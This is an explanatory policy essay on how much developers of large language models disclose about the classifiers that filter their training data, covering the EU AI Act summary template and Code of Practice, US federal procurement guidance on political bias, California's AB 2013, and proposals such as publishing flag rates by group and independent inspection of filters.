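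Most of the template is about where the data came from. Developers must name their large public datasets and any models on the market that they used to generate synthetic training data. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. An outsider could use that list to spot some kinds of filtering, for example if a major newspaper were missing.

Only one field in the template directly concerns content classifiers. It requires a general description of any measures for removing illegal content, such as "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers". The Commission calls such measures advisable when the data probably includes illegal material, but the template doesn't require them.

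Several exceptions keep other classifiers out of the summary. The field on illegal content excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing text to make the model more capable, so it doesn't cover quality filters. The section on synthetic data excludes AI models that clean or enrich data, so a developer needn't name a language model it used as a classifier. No field requires developers to report thresholds, labelling instructions or error rates for different groups.

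A classifier's name can reveal what a developer filtered for, because classifiers have their own categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics. When Stranisci and colleagues ran it on sentences that no pretraining filter had flagged, that category accounted for 22.8% of its "unsafe" labels. A developer could clean its training data with Qwen3Guard and complete the whole template without disclosing that it had filtered for political sensitivity.

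The Commission left out such details partly to protect trade secrets, including "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". The summary is also meant largely to help people enforce legal rights such as copyright, which depend more on where text came from than on how a developer filtered it. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen defended the template as easy to use and a way to help companies comply, according to the IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025).

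The argument about trade secrets is reasonable for word lists and model designs, but weaker for error rates. Knowing that a filter removes twice as many pages about women as about men wouldn't help a competitor build a better filter. The Commission also hopes that summaries will help companies judge how diverse a model's training data is. A list of sources is a poor guide to diversity, since two developers can both start from Common Crawl and keep very different parts of it.

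### The code of practice

Regulators can learn more than the public. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form for documenting a model. The table shows the four fields most relevant to classifiers.

| Field | Recommended length | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer obtained, selected and labelled data | 300 words | Regulators |
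| How it cleaned and processed the data | 300 words | Regulators and companies that build on the model |
| How it detected unsuitable sources | 400 words | Regulators |
| How it dealt with identifiable biases in the data | 200 words | Regulators |

The regulators (the EU's AI Office and national authorities) see this information only if the AI Office requests it for a stated legal purpose, and they must keep it confidential. Developers who sign the code agree to provide any other information the AI Office needs for its work, so the office could request error rates by group.

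But the form doesn't require a developer to measure those error rates, and its field on biases has no specific place for biases that a filter adds. A developer could use that field to describe a toxicity filter as a way to reduce prejudice, without checking how much harmless writing about minorities it removes.

The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises open text boxes like these because companies can complete them while disclosing very little. It calls this "transparency washing" and proposes specific criteria for describing how a company curated its data. Even a conscientious developer would struggle to describe a process like Olmo 3's in 300 words, because that process used several classifiers at each of several stages.

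The code is voluntary. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show another way that they meet them. Most open-source models are exempt from this documentation, though not from the public summary.

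### What developers have published

Large developers were slow to publish their summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries by January 20, 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. None of the four came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year before the Commission could enforce the rule.

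That year ended on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

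The AI Accountability Lab, the Irish research group behind Blankvoort and colleagues' study, runs a public tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and listed another 46 models that appeared to need one. The threat of fines probably helped increase the number of summaries, but many contain little detail. Summaries from the largest American developers mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness.

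Vague wording is one reason for the low grades. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised Microsoft for writing that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The lab also found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires this.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* states that some public datasets go through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering". This description could apply to a filter that treats all dialects equally or to one as uneven as the C4 blocklist.

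The grades mainly measure how well a developer completed the template, so a developer can get a good grade without documenting its filters well. Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, but the most useful information about its toxicity filter is in the model's technical report. There, Hernández-Cano and colleagues explain how they labelled text and say that they removed the same percentage in each language. The template didn't require them to publish that rule, but because they did, outsiders can criticise it.

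In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford researchers assess how much developers disclose. Their question about how developers acquire data also focuses on sources. For the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* answers this question by quoting the company's documentation for Claude 4, which lists public web pages, other companies, paid contractors, users who agreed to share their data, and Anthropic itself. The list helps website owners who want to know about crawling, but it doesn't show how much of each source remained after filtering.

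The AI Office may struggle to examine filters closely. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. A small team can check whether a developer has completed a form, but testing a classifier requires specialists and access to the data.

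### "Woke AI" and federal purchasing

The main US federal rule on political bias in AI applies to what the government buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued that December by the White House budget director, explains how agencies should apply the order when they buy language models.

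The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be nonpartisan. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

Because this definition depends on intent, it deals poorly with classifier errors. If a filter accidentally removed more conservative than progressive articles, the developer wouldn't have broken the rule, even if the model ended up as slanted as one trained with a deliberately biased filter. But correcting the imbalance would be a deliberate choice about political content, and the guidance doesn't explain how an agency should judge it.

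Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) points out that the order also names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the agendas it opposes. This might make OpenAI's reweighting of the DALL·E 2 data, which restored the balance between "woman" and "man", harder to defend to an agency than the filters that had disturbed that balance.

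Vendors must provide an acceptable-use policy, at least one document describing the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also request more, including:

- steps in pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy;
- the kinds of output that safety filters block;
- results of tests for political bias;
- changes made to comply with another government's rules, which would cover a Chinese model filtered to meet China's standards.

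The guidance can therefore cover training data, but only if an agency asks about it. It mentions classifiers only as something a reseller might add to control a model's output. It also tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable.

The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* described the guidance as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias. The guidance itself lists bias tests among the extra items an agency may request, and it sets no passing score.

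Vought argues that the policy will increase trust in AI. Officials who rely on a model can't see how its developer trained it, so they have good reason to want protection against a hidden slant. Bias tests could also reveal the effects of a skewed filter that the vendor didn't know about, as happened with DALL·E 2.

The strongest objection is that the order leaves "ideological" judgments largely undefined and gives an example from only one side of American politics. Agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, so a cautious vendor may avoid anything that current officials might dislike. Unclear rules on political content encourage similar caution in China. The pressure is weaker in the United States because a company can sell a different model to other customers, though maintaining two versions costs money.

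The guidance gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the principles to its purchasing staff in a May letter. National security systems are exempt, though the guidance encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

### California's training-data law

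California's Training Data Transparency Act, or AB 2013, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, whether or not they sell to the government. They must disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data and for what purpose, so the requirement covers quality filters as well as filters for illegal content.

But a developer could probably comply by stating that it filtered data to improve quality and safety. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic used broad descriptions and left out details of particular datasets. Companies consider those details competitively sensitive, and the law's wording allows general descriptions. The filings take developers little work and give the public a basic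 record, but not enough information to find a biased filter.

### Publishing flag rates by group

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish how often their filters flag text about different groups. They could use Stranisci and colleagues' audit as a template and, unlike outside researchers, apply it to their own private filters.

The developer should take a random sample of the unfiltered crawl, because rates calculated only on flagged text can be misleading. To estimate a flag rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

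n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

mentions of the group. For a rate of about 4% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 5,900 mentions. If one page in 10,000 mentions the group, the developer has to search about 59 million pages. That is only about 0.02% of the 252.6 billion web documents that the Olmo team started with. The formula assumes that the mentions are independent, so the developer would need more if many came from the same websites.

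Flag rates would have revealed the C4 blocklist's effect on pages about gay people. They would be most useful if they covered the whole filtering process, since small differences in keep rates at each step can add up to a large one. Developers should also compare pages on the same subject, so that readers can distinguish a bias against women from a rule against pornography.

These figures would hardly help anyone evade a filter, because they don't reveal which words it flags or its threshold. But they also wouldn't show if a filter that treats groups equally removes one side's political opinions. Detecting that would require flag rates by political stance, and the classifier used to identify stance would make its own errors.

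### Raters with different views

Some biases come from the beliefs of the raters who label the examples. Recruiting a more varied group won't help much if the developer then takes a majority vote. If eight raters from one community call a joke offensive and two from another call it harmless, the label will be "offensive", just as it would have been without the two. The developer could instead keep separate labels for each community. Someone would still have to decide what to do when the labels conflict, but if the developer made that decision openly, outsiders could see it and argue with it.

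This could be expensive, because collecting five ratings per text from each of four communities takes 20 times as many ratings as asking one person. When a language model does the labelling, a developer could save money by having a varied group write the model's instructions and check a sample of its labels. The Apertus team did something similar for post-training when it surveyed residents about its charter.

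Varied raters wouldn't fix every bias, since a classifier can learn to treat an identity term as a sign of abuse even when every label is correct. Publishing who the raters were and what instructions they received would reveal some of a classifier's limits, but it would help people evade the classifier much less than access to it would.

### Independent inspection

A developer who wanted to slant a model could publish accurate flag rates for gender and region while filtering by political opinion, or publish false figures. To catch this, an inspector would need access to the unfiltered data, the classifiers and the training code. The inspector could rerun the classifiers on a sample and read what they removed. The training code is needed because a method like IF-Guide can steer a model away from certain text during training without deleting any of it.

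To find out whether a filter changes a model's values, the inspector could train small models with and without it. Tice and colleagues paid about $35,000 for each model with 6.9 billion parameters, so training three with the filter and three without would cost about $210,000. The inspector would need several of each because chance can make two identically trained models behave differently. The results might not hold for a much larger model, but they would be better evidence than any current disclosure provides.

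An inspector could examine a filter without helping people evade it, as long as the details stayed confidential. EU law allows part of such an inspection, since the AI Office can request information and the Commission can evaluate models. But testing only the finished model could reveal a slant without showing whether a classifier caused it. The US purchasing guidance relies on documents from vendors and doesn't provide for inspecting their filters. The AI Accountability Lab is independent of developers, but it can assess only what they publish.

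### Open filters and datasets

Publishing the filters and data would let anyone look for problems, including ones the developer or an inspector hadn't considered. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 because the blocklist was public. Ceron and colleagues could study political content only in the training data of open models, and they argue that policy should require developers to be more open about their data. Open classifiers would also reduce researchers' dependence on a single company, a dependence that became a problem with Perspective.

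The final dataset doesn't show what the filters removed, so developers would also need to publish the unfiltered text, or at least a way to collect it again. This could expose private information or infringe copyright, and it would give competitors the results of expensive work.

Open filters are also the easiest to evade, since a spammer or propagandist could rewrite a page until it passed. For dangerous subjects, publishing the deleted documents would give people the information the developer wanted to keep out of the model.

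Publishing a filter only after training would reduce the risk of evasion, because rewriting a page doesn't change the copy a crawler has already made. Evaders would benefit only if the developer used the same filter on a later crawl. Developers could therefore publish the filters they have stopped using and let inspectors examine current ones in private. For filters on dangerous subjects, they could publish precision and recall but keep the word lists and deleted text confidential.
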